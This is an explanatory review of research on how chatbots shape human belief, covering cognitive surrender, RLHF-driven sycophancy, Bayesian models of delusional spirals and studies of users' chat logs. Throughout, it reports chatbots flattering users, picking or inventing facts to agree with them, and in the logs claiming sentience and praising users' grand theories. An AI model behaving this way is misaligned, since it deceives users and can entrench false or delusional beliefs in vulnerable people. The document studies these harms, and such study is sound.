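A user can have either gap without the other. Someone who knows only a chatbot's average accuracy can be well calibrated but unable to tell which answers are wrong. Conversely, if 70 of 100 answers are correct, a user might give the correct ones a 95% chance of being right and the wrong ones 75%. This user overestimates the chatbot's accuracy but can still tell which answers to check first.

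Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, even when the answers were no more accurate. This may help explain why long messages work well for persuasive chatbots. A long answer can contain more evidence, but people also seem to trust it somewhat more just because it is long.

Steyvers and colleagues narrowed both gaps by matching how certain an explanation sounded to how confident the model was. But companies may have little reason to adopt this method. *Personalized to Persuade* cites a study of an AI search engine in which first-person expressions of uncertainty made users trust the system less and made them less likely to agree with its answers.

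Showing people evidence does not always stop them from being confident when they are wrong. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) tested people who judged claims with the help of AI explanations or retrieved evidence. Their average confidence was above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, even when they were wrong. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found this effect even when the advice was wrong and people had an incentive to be accurate. If people stop recognising that they don't know something, they lose one of the usual reasons to check.

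### Handing over a task or a judgement

Someone who uses a calculator to split a restaurant bill hands over the division, which psychologists call cognitive offloading, but still decides what to divide and would notice if the answer were far too high. If she instead asks a chatbot who owes what and pays whatever it suggests, she also relies on it to judge whether the answer is right.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, define "cognitive surrender" as adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. Psychologists commonly distinguish fast, intuitive thinking (System 1) from slow, deliberate thinking (System 2), and Shaw and Nave add AI as System 3. Surrender differs from cognitive offloading, in which people use the AI's output as part of their own deliberation. People who surrender may glance at the problem before asking the AI, but they adopt its answer without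 deliberating.

A student might ask a chatbot to multiply two large numbers in the middle of a proof, or to write the whole proof. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) uses this distinction to explain why generative AI reduced what students learned from maths problems while calculators and spreadsheets had not. The older tools left the reasoning to the student. This is plausible, but the students also spent less time on the problems, which could have reduced their learning by itself.

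### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

Shaw and Nave tested cognitive surrender in three experiments using seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test. In these puzzles, the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

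In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, chosen at random, with a short explanation each time. People with access to the chatbot used it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93% of its correct answers and 80% of its wrong ones.

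People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access to the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. The last two figures include puzzles where people chose not to ask it.

The harm was smaller than the 80% figure suggests. People consulted the chatbot on 53% of the puzzles where it was wrong, so they adopted its wrong answer on about 42% of them (0.53 × 0.80). But accuracy fell by only 14 points compared with working alone. Many of those who followed the chatbot would probably have made the same mistake without it, because its answer was the intuitive one.

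This also makes it hard to tell who stopped checking. Some people may have copied the answer without thinking. Others may have compared it with their own first thought and stopped when the two agreed. That check often catches false claims, but it fails here because the first thought is also wrong. Shaw and Nave define surrender by a lack of scrutiny, but their main measures record which answers people gave rather than how carefully they thought.

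The second experiment, with 485 people, limited some of them to 30 seconds per puzzle. Without the chatbot, the time limit cut accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. The limit did not make people turn to the chatbot more often, perhaps because asking it also took time. It also did not measurably affect how well people distinguished the chatbot's correct answers from its wrong ones. People with the time limit followed 72% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 75% for people without it.

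In the third experiment, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned after every puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the group without rewards or feedback, and followed its correct answers slightly more often. This suggests that people could have avoided at least some of the usual errors. The rewards may have made people try harder, or the feedback may have taught them that the chatbot was unreliable. The experiment cannot separate these effects because the same people received both rewards and feedback.

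People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow it when it was wrong. In the first experiment, the odds of following wrong advice were about 3.5 times as high for each standard deviation of extra trust. Participants rated their trust after finishing the puzzles, so some may have reported more trust because they had just relied on the chatbot.

Access to the chatbot raised people's average confidence from 65.3% to 77.0%, but their accuracy with it was about 51% because the chatbot was wrong about half the time. If the confidence ratings measure expected accuracy, people with the chatbot were overconfident by about 26 points. People working alone were already overconfident by nearly 20 points, so the chatbot increased overconfidence that mostly existed without it.

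### When it makes sense to defer

Shaw and Nave accept that cognitive surrender is not inherently irrational, because deferring to a more accurate system can be the best policy. Chatbots usually solve puzzles like these, but the researchers deliberately made theirs fail. The experiments therefore show how vulnerable people are when a normally reliable source fails, but not that people were foolish to rely on it.

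A small invented case shows when deferring helps. An accountant faces 100 questions, half about tax and half about medicine:

| Questions | Correct if she answers alone | Correct if she always follows the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 50 about tax | 45 | 35 |
| 50 about medicine | 25 | 45 |
| All 100 | 70 | 80 |

If she always defers, her total rises from 70 to 80, but she gets 10 fewer answers right on the subject she knows best. If she defers only on medicine, she gets 90 right. To do that, she has to judge for herself which source is better on each subject, but she doesn't have to check every answer.

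Shaw and Nave's results make it possible to estimate how accurate a chatbot must be before access to it helps. If it is right with probability p, expected accuracy is:

p × accuracy when it is right + (1 − p) × accuracy when it is wrong

The break-even point is where this equals the accuracy of people working alone. For the first experiment, it is (45.8 − 31.5) ÷ (71.0 − 31.5), or about 36%.

| Experiment | Correct alone | Correct when chatbot is right | Correct when chatbot is wrong | Break-even accuracy of chatbot |
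|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 36% |
| Third, no rewards or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 31% |
| Third, rewards and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 53% |

In the first experiment, people averaged about 51% correct with a chatbot that was wrong half the time, compared with 46% alone. With rewards and feedback, people did so much better alone that the same chatbot no longer helped. The estimates for the third experiment are rough because each participant answered only one puzzle without access to the chatbot.

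The break-even point could be higher for other kinds of question. On these puzzles, the chatbot's wrong answers often replaced wrong answers that people would have given anyway. A doctor who gives up a correct diagnosis for a chatbot's mistake loses more. The calculation also assumes that the chatbot's past accuracy predicts whether its next answer will be right. That assumption fails if a campaign has instructed the chatbot to mislead on one subject. A user could have received years of good answers about recipes and spreadsheets and still have no evidence about the chatbot's answers on that subject.

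## How a user and a chatbot can reinforce each other's claims

In the puzzle experiments, hidden instructions fixed the chatbot's answers in advance, but in an ordinary conversation the user's messages help determine what the chatbot writes. Someone who mentions a suspicion may get a reply that supports it, state the suspicion more firmly and then get stronger support. In this kind of feedback loop, each message strengthens the next, so the belief grows without new evidence from outside the conversation.

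### What makes it a loop

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that his neighbour may be opening his post. The chatbot replies that missing letters are a worrying sign. He then recalls an envelope that arrived torn and offers it as proof, and the chatbot treats the tampering as a pattern. By the fifth message they are discussing what to tell the police, although nobody has checked with the post office or the neighbour.

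*The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) separates four kinds of influence in a conversation between a user and a chatbot. The chatbot's messages affect the user's later ones, the user's affect the chatbot's, and each party's messages affect what that party writes later. Only the influence between user and chatbot makes a loop, but each party's influence on itself can keep the loop going, because a person may become attached to a claim after repeating it several times and a chatbot may stay consistent with its earlier replies.

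In a feedback loop, the user sets the direction, so two people with opposite suspicions can talk with the same chatbot and end up further apart. A campaign's chatbot instead argues for a position that somebody chose beforehand, whatever the user thinks.

An echo chamber is a group whose members mostly hear one another's views, so a belief that only one member holds will get little support there. Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues (2026) point out in *Playing with the dials of belief* that a chatbot's agreement often reflects the user's own beliefs rather than any social consensus. A person talking with a chatbot can therefore develop a belief that no community holds.

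A user and a chatbot can reinforce each other's claims when the user seeks agreement and the chatbot adapts to what the user says, which it can do within seconds. A woman who reads only newspapers that share her politics is also looking for confirmation, but the newspapers don't rewrite their next edition to suit her.

A user and a chatbot can reinforce each other's claims without anyone intending it. The user may want to find out the truth, and the developer may only want answers that people like.

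### Why training on approval produces sycophancy

Developers commonly tune chatbots through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People choose between pairs of answers, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices. The developer then adjusts the chatbot so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model. If people tend to choose answers that agree with the user, those answers get higher scores.

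Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how this training can turn a slight preference into a larger change in behaviour. In their idealised version, the chance of each answer after training is proportional to:

chance before training × e^(β × score)

Suppose a model agrees with a user's mistake 20% of the time before training, and every agreeing answer scores 0.5 higher than every correction. If β, the strength of the training, is 2, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e, or about 2.7, and the model then agrees 40% of the time. If corrections scored 0.5 higher instead, agreement would drop to 8%. A model that almost never agreed with the mistake before training would change little either way.

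Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on questions where the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on 30% to 40% of the questions. When the researchers generated several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the rest.

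Sycophancy therefore wins approval only some of the time. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, found the same in three large collections of human choices between answers. In the collection where people most favored agreeable answers, they chose the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of cases and the less agreeable one in 24.9%. Much of this preference concerned claims the user was right about.

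The results also depended on who was choosing between the answers. When users made false claims about morality or relationships, voters on Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing models, favoured the more agreeable answer by 23 percentage points. In a dataset collected from people in five countries to capture diverse values, participants favoured the less agreeable answer by 2 points.

Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters might reward agreement because a supportive answer can seem kinder than a correction, or because they may share the user's mistake. The second reason should matter most when the person who asked the question also rates the answer, as when users press a thumbs-up button. In April 2025 OpenAI added a training signal from these buttons to an update of GPT-4o, then withdrew the update within days because it was too sycophantic. The company's early assessment was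 that the signal and other changes, including one to memory, may have combined to cause the problem.

Replacing human raters with an AI judge does not necessarily reduce sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a language model to write grading rules for values such as supportiveness. The rules rewarded answers to users that "validate their views" and penalised answers that challenged them. The researchers then trained a small model under rules that favoured each of 20 values, and separately under rules that favoured the opposite of each. Training under rules that favoured the values produced inappropriate agreement in 39.9% of test answers, compared with 36.9% under the opposite rules. The experiment shows a possible cause of sycophancy but not how common it is, because the researchers had picked values likely to show an effect, and randomly chosen values gave mixed results.

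### How the user's messages shape the next reply

People often test an idea by looking for cases that fit it. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) illustrates this with a classic task in which people try to discover the rule behind the numbers 2-4-6. Someone who suspects "even numbers that go up by two" will usually try 8-10-12, and seldom a sequence that would prove the guess wrong. If the real rule is "increasing numbers", every such test succeeds and makes the wrong guess seem more likely.

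This habit is often sensible, for example when a person is looking for something rare. It causes trouble when the source of the answers also favours the guess. A search for "caffeine health risks" returns a one-sided selection of existing pages. A chatbot can give an even more one-sided answer because it writes new text to fit the question.

The chatbot also receives the earlier messages in the conversation each time it replies, and many chatbots add a stored profile of the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured how this material affected 14 models, using 3,298 messages that invited agreement. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Somebody else's profile made little difference, and a long conversation about maths and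 science slightly reduced inappropriate agreement, so length alone did not cause the increase.

In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had five models give personal advice with and without context from 38 American students' conversations with a chatbot over two weeks. Adding a memory profile of the student increased overly agreeable advice by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini, but had no significant effect for GPT 5.1.

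*Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) found that over ten rounds of objections, models became more likely to adopt the user's side of a debate, especially when the objections drew heavily on personal experience.

Chatbots disagree less with users who sound unwilling to hear disagreement. In tests by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, models agreed inappropriately with 34% of messages that signalled little openness to other views and 14% of those that signalled a lot. If people sound less open as they become more convinced, a chatbot will be least likely to correct them when they most need it. However, the tests scored single replies to messages written in advance, so they show how a user's words affect a chatbot but not how its reply affects the user.

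### A rational user and a sycophantic chatbot

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, joined both directions of influence in a mathematical model. A simulated user wants to know whether vaccines are safe. They are in fact safe, but she starts at 50%. Each round of the conversation has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, choosing it in proportion to her belief. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are safe, she says so in 70% of such rounds and says that they are dangerous in the other 30%.
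2. The chatbot draws two relevant facts, such as a study result and a news report. Each has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth and a 40% chance of pointing away from it.
3. The chatbot replies with one fact. With probability π, the reply is sycophantic, meaning that the chatbot picks whatever would most support the opinion she has just stated, even if it has to invent it. Otherwise it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it truthfully.
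4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence.

The user takes every reply as an impartial report. A fact in favour of safety is 1.5 times as likely (60 ÷ 40) if vaccines are safe as if they are dangerous, so she multiplies her odds that they are safe by 1.5 when she hears one, and divides them by 1.5 when she hears a fact against safety.

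The chatbot only supports what she has just said and has no goal of convincing her that vaccines are dangerous, but her next opinion depends on its reply. Chandra and colleagues count a conversation as a catastrophic delusional spiral if she becomes at least 99% sure of the false view within 100 rounds. If she starts at 50%, reaching that level takes 12 more replies supporting the false view than opposing it.

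### Ten agreeable replies

The same arithmetic shows how quickly agreement can add up. Suppose a user is 55% sure of a claim and gets ten agreeable replies. She treats each as independent evidence that multiplies her odds by 1.5:

(0.55 ÷ 0.45) × 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 70

Odds of 70 to 1 correspond to a probability of about 98.6%. If the chatbot would have agreed whether the claim was true or false, its replies are not evidence for or against it. A user who knows this multiplies her odds by 1 after each reply, so her probability stays at 55%.

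Another user might believe that half of the replies are automatic agreement and half are impartial. She expects the chatbot to agree 80% of the time if the claim is true and 70% of the time if it is false. Each agreeing reply should then multiply her odds that the claim is true by 80 ÷ 70, or about 1.14, and ten such replies bring her confidence to 82%. If all ten were automatic, she has been misled even though she allowed for sycophancy.

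*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) uses the term "correlation neglect" for mistaking agreement between connected sources for independent confirmation. Ten eyewitness accounts of a car running a red light are strong evidence that it did, but if one person tells another the story, hearing it repeated back ten times gives the first person no further evidence.

Batista and Griffiths give the general proof. If a chatbot produces examples by assuming that the user's guess is right, then updating on them is circular. A group of rational users gets no closer to the truth on average, but each member grows more certain. For instance, 1,000 people might start out 55% confident in a claim, with 550 of them stating the claim and 450 stating its opposite. After ten agreeable replies each, the first group is 98.6% confident in the claim and the second is 2.1% confident. The average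 is still about 55%, but hardly anyone is still unsure. This can happen even if none of them is biased towards confirming what they already believe.

### What the simulations found

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations at each level of sycophancy, from π = 0 to π = 1 in steps of 0.1. They then repeated the simulations with a chatbot that could choose which facts to report but not invent any, and with a user who knew the chatbot might be sycophantic.

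| Chatbot | User assumes impartial replies | User knows replies may be sycophantic |
|---|---|---|
| May invent facts | Spirals increase with sycophancy, reaching 50% of conversations when every reply is sycophantic | Far fewer spirals, but more than with an impartial chatbot when 10% to 50% of replies are sycophantic |
| Reports only true facts | Fewer spirals than with invented facts, but still an increase from 10% sycophancy upwards | Few spirals, but a clear increase from 20% sycophancy upwards |

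When the chatbot was sycophantic in every reply and could invent facts, the user's first opinion largely determined the outcome, and half of the simulated users started with the wrong opinion. A chatbot that invented facts at random also caused spirals, but fewer of them. Its inventions didn't depend on the user's opinion, so it didn't give her more support as she grew more confident.

A sycophantic chatbot can mislead with true facts by choosing which of two to report. If the user says that vaccines are dangerous, an impartial chatbot reports a fact that supports her claim 40% of the time. A sycophantic one can do so whenever at least one of the two facts supports it, which happens 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²). This is paltering, although the chatbot here has no conclusion of its own to promote. The user is safer than with invented facts because when both facts contradict her, the chatbot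 has to report one of them.

### A user who expects sycophancy

The informed user in the model knows how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies but not how often the chatbot is sycophantic. She works this out during the conversation while also judging whether vaccines are safe. If nearly every reply supports what she has just said, she soon recognises the pattern and ignores the replies, so her belief that vaccines are safe stays close to 50%. This is why spirals became rarer once 60% or more of the replies were sycophantic.

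Moderate sycophancy is harder for a user to deal with. Some of the chatbot's replies are impartial, so she is right to learn from it, but she can't tell which ones. Sycophancy is hardest to recognise when the chatbot selects true facts, because this creates a less noticeable pattern than inventing facts does. For the informed user, a chatbot limited to true facts caused more spirals than one that could make facts up.

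However, an informed user rarely goes this badly wrong. If she starts at 50%, updates correctly and accurately understands what the chatbot might be doing, then by probability theory her chance of ever becoming 99% sure of a falsehood is at most about 1 in 99, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she considers possible. Chandra and colleagues reply that even small risks matter, since 0.1% of a billion users is a million people.

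Conlon and Schwardmann are more optimistic in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026). In their model, users expect some sycophancy and correct for it, so a chatbot misleads them only when it is more sycophantic than they are used to. This fits their experiment, in which advice from a sycophantic chatbot still brought people with opposite leanings closer together. Both models can be right, because people may correct for sycophancy well on average while a few conversations still go very wrong.

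### Technological folie à deux

Psychiatrists use the term *folie à deux* for a delusion that two people share and reinforce in each other. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues argue in *Technological folie à deux* (2025) that something similar can happen between a person and a chatbot. In British clinics, two of the researchers had met patients with emerging psychosis or mania whose chatbot use seemed to fit this pattern.

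In one account, users tend to favour information that fits their existing beliefs, reason towards comforting conclusions and see human qualities in machines. The chatbot is sycophantic and can take on whatever role the conversation suggests. The user treats each reply as confirmation from a knowledgeable outsider. The strengthened belief then enters the conversation history and influences the next reply.

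In this account, the loop can strengthen both the original worry and the belief that the chatbot is a companion who understands. That belief may lead people to spend less time with friends who would question the worry. Dohnány and colleagues expect the risk to be greatest for people who are isolated, and for people with psychosis, who often become very confident on little evidence.

One study tested whether a user and a chatbot can influence each other by having OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini play both roles in 300 conversations of ten turns. The simulated users varied in how paranoid they were at the start. The chatbot had one of six personalities, from one that reinforced paranoia to one that asked questions. Each conversation began with the user wondering whether colleagues had deliberately left them out of a lunch. Another copy of GPT-4o-mini rated the paranoia in every message from 1 to 10.

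A more paranoid message from either side predicted a more paranoid reply from the other. The coefficient was 0.450 from user to chatbot and 0.374 from chatbot to user, after the researchers adjusted for how paranoid each side had already been. Multiplying the two suggests, roughly, that one extra point of paranoia from the user would, through the chatbot's reply, raise the user's own paranoia by about 0.17 points. Mutual influence alone would therefore fade rather than make paranoia grow without limit, unless each side's tendency to stay paranoid, or a steady push from the chatbot's personality, kept the paranoia going.

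The simulation is weak evidence about people. Two copies of one model may echo each other more readily than a person and a chatbot would, and a third copy did the rating. The researchers also instructed some of the chatbots to reinforce paranoia. They accept that simulated users can reveal little about human thinking, and present the result as evidence that GPT-4o-mini adapts to a paranoid user in potentially unhelpful ways.

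### Settings that might change how much people believe

Morrin and colleagues ask which features of a chatbot could strengthen or weaken such a loop. They treat a chatbot's replies as testimony and define the "precision" of that testimony as the weight a person gives it compared with their existing beliefs. Developers control many of the features that might affect this weight, and users control some.

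| Feature | Hypothesised effect on belief |
|---|---|
| Longer memory | Old themes return, so that separate conversations seem to form one continuous story |
| Warm, affirming tone | The user gives the replies more weight and may become attached to the chatbot |
| More personalisation | Arguments fit the user's outlook, so fewer alternatives come up |
| Slower replies | The user has more time to notice problems and ask other people |
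| More varied wording | New interpretations appear, though an unusual phrase can feel like a revelation |

In the example of ten agreeable replies, the multiplier represents how much weight the user gives each reply. If a more questioning tone reduced the multiplier from 1.5 to 1.2, the user would end at 88% confidence instead of 98.6%. The chatbot's memory could also change which replies the user gets, as the tests with user profiles suggest.

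These effects are hypotheses, and Morrin and colleagues say it is still unclear which features matter most. They expect tone and other social features to matter more than technical settings such as the randomness of the wording. They think that in most clinical cases a chatbot contributes to a delusion but is not its only cause. Someone who is already becoming unwell may use a chatbot more often to seek reassurance, so heavy use can be a result of the illness as well as a cause.

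### How realistic the assumptions are

The model by Chandra and colleagues keeps the share of sycophantic replies constant throughout a conversation. They estimate the real-world share at roughly 50% to 70%, based on earlier tests with medical and mathematical questions. Batista and Griffiths note that in the same tests, models switched from a correct to an incorrect answer in only 14.7% of cases, so the rate of harmful agreement may be much lower. When given no user profile, the 14 models tested by Bhattacharjee and colleagues agreed inappropriately with 0.2% to 48% of messages, depending on the model.

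If a chatbot becomes more sycophantic as it learns about its user, long conversations are more dangerous than the model predicts. Developers can also reduce sycophancy. Conlon and Schwardmann compared 102 language models from 17 companies and found no trend towards greater sycophancy over time.

The simulated user also has no other source of information, which makes the loop much harder to escape. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) extends the model and includes the genuineness of a user's sources as one influence that can move an opinion between a delusional interpretation and a more accurate one. Suppose the user who has reached 98.6% confidence finds a test result that is 20 times as likely if her claim is false. Her confidence drops to 78%, and a second independent result of the same strength lowers it to 15%. The evidence will have less effect if she takes it to the chatbot and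 it helps her explain it away.

Real users differ from the simulated one in other ways. The simulated user states an opinion in every round, whereas a person can ask a neutral question that gives the chatbot nothing to agree with. She also treats every reply as new evidence, but people may notice that a chatbot is repeating itself, lose interest or stop chatting. And she starts out 50% sure of the claim, while most people would find it very unlikely that they live in a simulation or have overturned physics. If she started at 1%, she would need 23 more replies in favour than against to reach 99%, almost twice as many as from 50%.

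Chandra and colleagues argue that an ideal reasoner sets an upper limit on how well people can resist a sycophantic chatbot. But the user who assumes the replies are impartial is ideal only in how she updates her beliefs, because she is wrong about where the replies come from. A stubborn person who ignored the chatbot would learn nothing from it, but she would resist it better than this user because she would never spiral.

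## Evidence of reinforcement in real conversations

Simulations cannot show whether real people fall into a feedback loop with a chatbot. The strongest evidence about people comes from experiments that randomly assign them to an agreeable or a critical chatbot. Agreement makes people more certain that they are right, but the researchers fix the chatbot's attitude in advance, so they test only how the chatbot influences the person and not how the person influences the chatbot. Chat logs from people who developed delusions contain influence in both directions, but they lack random assignment and a comparison group of ordinary users.

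### Agreement in personal quarrels

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 participants recalled a quarrel of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. One version of the chatbot endorsed the user's actions about as often as leading commercial models do, and the other disapproved of them. People who talked with the agreeable version rated themselves 1.0 point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale. They were also 0.5 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

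In the other two experiments, participants imagined being someone whom Reddit users had blamed for a dispute, and read a single reply. The differences were larger, at 1.5 to 2.0 points for feeling in the right and 1.0 to 1.5 points for willingness to make amends. People may be easier to sway about an imagined dispute than about their own. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who received critical advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who received agreeable advice. This analysis was exploratory, but writing an apology is closer to making one than rating willingness on a scale is.

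These figures compare agreement with criticism, so they don't show the effect of agreement alone. In the live conversations, the average ratings were about 5.2 after agreement and 4.2 after criticism. If the same people would have rated themselves 4.9 without any advice, agreement raised their ratings by only 0.3 points and criticism lowered them by 0.7. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version and explain that people often took neutral replies as approval.

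One of the experiments also varied whether participants thought the reply came from a person or an AI. They trusted the source more when they thought it was a person, but agreement changed their judgement by about the same amount in both cases. This matches the research on labels, in which knowing that an AI wrote a message hardly changed its effect.

Participants rated the agreeable replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and said they were more likely to return for similar advice. Some called the agreeable chatbot "objective" or "fair". If people do return because a chatbot agrees with them, a slower reinforcement loop could develop over weeks, but the experiments measured whether participants intended to return, not whether they did.

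### Agreement about politics

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people. Hedrih (2026) describes the design in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*. Participants discussed gun control, abortion, immigration or universal healthcare with a chatbot instructed either to affirm or to question their view. A control group chatted about owning dogs and cats.

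Conversations with the agreeable chatbot made attitudes more extreme and more certain, and conversations with the critical one did the opposite. Extremity means distance from the middle of the scale. If a supporter of gun control moves from 70 to 75 and an opponent moves from 30 to 25, both have become more extreme, although their average is still 50. Reporting only average support would not reveal this change.

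In the third experiment, some versions of an agreeable chatbot supplied facts on the user's side, while others only praised and affirmed the user. The one-sided facts accounted for the change in how extreme and certain people's views were, while affirmation accounted for how much they enjoyed the conversation. Compliments may therefore entrench a political view less than supporting statistics do. This fits the finding that chatbots persuade mainly by supplying information. A developer who removed only the flattery could leave most of the entrenchment in place.

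Participants considered the agreeable chatbot unbiased and the critical one highly biased, although both had instructions to take a side. They also preferred the agreeable one when they could choose. After talking with it, they rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy.

### Advice that moves people towards the middle

Conlon and Schwardmann found the opposite overall effect when a chatbot gave advice on decisions. Their experiment had 1,500 participants and covered 30 kinds of decision, both moral and non-moral, with and without an objectively right answer. The chatbot flattered people and offered more considerations for their first leaning than against it, but its advice still moved them away from that leaning on average. Most of the experts the researchers surveyed had expected the reverse.

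Suppose a woman is inclined to take a job abroad and already has three reasons for going. A sycophantic chatbot repeats them and adds two reasons against, the cost of housing and the loss of her pension. Most of the reasons it gives support going, but only the two against are new to her, so she becomes less keen. The chatbot would entrench her view if it left those two out or replaced them with new reasons for going.

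Making the chatbot more sycophantic weakened the movement towards the middle, but this effect was smaller than the effect of the information. Rathje and colleagues instructed their agreeable chatbot to affirm the user's perspective, which probably left less room for opposing considerations. The topics also differed. People have usually heard the main arguments about abortion, but they may never have thought through an unfamiliar decision.

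The two teams' findings also differ on whether people want sycophancy. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants did not prefer a more sycophantic chatbot, whereas Rathje and colleagues' participants chose a sycophantic chatbot over one that challenged them. Both findings can be true if people dislike being contradicted but don't want extra flattery. A company could then make its chatbot less sycophantic without losing many users, as long as the chatbot did not become argumentative.

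### Judgements that drift with practice

Repeated exposure may matter more than one conversation. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, studied it with an image-recognition program instead of a chatbot. Their first experiment had three stages:

1. Fifty people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were sadder, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time.
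2. The researchers trained the program on these answers. It then answered "sad" for 65% of new groups.
3. Fifty new people worked with the program. They gave their own answer, saw the program's and could change theirs. Their own first answers were "sad" 51% of the time in the first round of this stage and 61% in the last.

People gave those first answers before seeing the program's, so they had learned its bias and were not just copying its answers. When another 50 people saw answers from humans instead, their judgements did not drift.

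The program exaggerated the bias because the answers it learned from were inconsistent. When a program cannot predict the answers from the faces, it scores best by always choosing the more common answer. Glickman and Sharot confirmed this by training the program on random answers, 53% of which were "sad". It then answered "sad" every time. When they trained it on correct answers with the same small bias, the bias did not grow.

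People's beliefs about the source mattered more here than in political conversations. They changed 33% of their answers when the program disagreed with them, but only 17% when the researchers had told them the program was another person. People may reasonably expect a machine to be better than a stranger at averaging 12 faces, but not at answering questions about abortion.

In a second experiment, people estimated what share of moving dots went to the right. A program that overestimated by about 25 points pushed their estimates up by about 2 points, while an accurate program reduced their average error from 15.0 points to 13.5. The two programs had equally strong effects, yet people thought the accurate one had influenced them more. People may therefore not notice when a biased program shifts their judgement.

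These experiments come closer to a loop than the ones on sycophancy, because people's bias shaped the program, whose bias then influenced people. But nobody retrained the program on the third group's answers to see whether the next group drifted further. The program also learned from one group and influenced another, whereas a chatbot can adapt to one person within a single conversation.

A full test would need two groups of users to discuss the same harmless question with a chatbot. In one group, the chatbot would respond to each new message as usual. In the other, it would support the user's first opinion with the same firmness, however sure the user became. If the first group became more certain than the second, the extra certainty would come from the loop itself and not just from hearing agreement.

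### Nineteen people's chat logs

Researchers cannot ethically try to give people delusions, so they have studied the records of people who already had them. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people. Some had answered a survey for users who felt that a chatbot had harmed them. Others came through the Human Line Project, a support group for people with such experiences, and a few were referred by journalists who had investigated their stories. The researchers excluded logs that showed no evidence of delusions.

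About half of the 19 logs involved new pseudoscientific theories, such as ones about faster-than-light travel, and about half discussed whether the AI was sentient. Some users felt that they had supernatural powers or that someone was watching them. One user began by writing fiction with the chatbot and came to believe it was a sentient version of a fictional character. Another died by suicide while exchanging messages with the chatbot.

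The team, which included a psychiatrist, read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes for what a message might contain. They then used a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, to score how well each code fitted each message, given the three messages before it. On a sample of 560 messages, the model's results matched the majority view of human raters 78% of the time.

| Content of the message | Share |
|---|---|
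| Chatbot ascribes grand significance to the user or the conversation | 37.5% of chatbot messages |
| Chatbot restates what the user said to signal understanding | 36.3% of chatbot messages |
| Chatbot claims or implies that it is sentient | 21.2% of chatbot messages |
| User shows delusional thinking | 15.5% of user messages |
| Chatbot claims that other people admire the user | 3.6% of chatbot messages |

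The paper gives the share of chatbot messages with some sign of sycophancy as more than 70% in one place and more than 80% in another. Both figures include messages that merely restate what the user said, which a good therapist or a polite call-centre worker also does. The chatbot's grand claims are stronger evidence of reinforcement, such as when it told a user that an idea was the kind of thing that becomes "multibillion-dollar IP".

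Even the 37.5% is hard to interpret without ordinary conversations for comparison. If the same chatbots also flattered contented users with grand claims in a third of their messages, those claims alone could not explain why these 19 people developed delusions. Moore and colleagues warn that their codes describe what happened in these logs and cannot be used to identify a delusional conversation.

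Some exchanges in the logs look like parts of a loop. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely to express it in the next three messages, and 3.9 times more likely to claim or imply sentience. Conversations also went on more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages. The romantic messages may have kept people talking, or people who were already attached may have talked longer and written more romantic messages.

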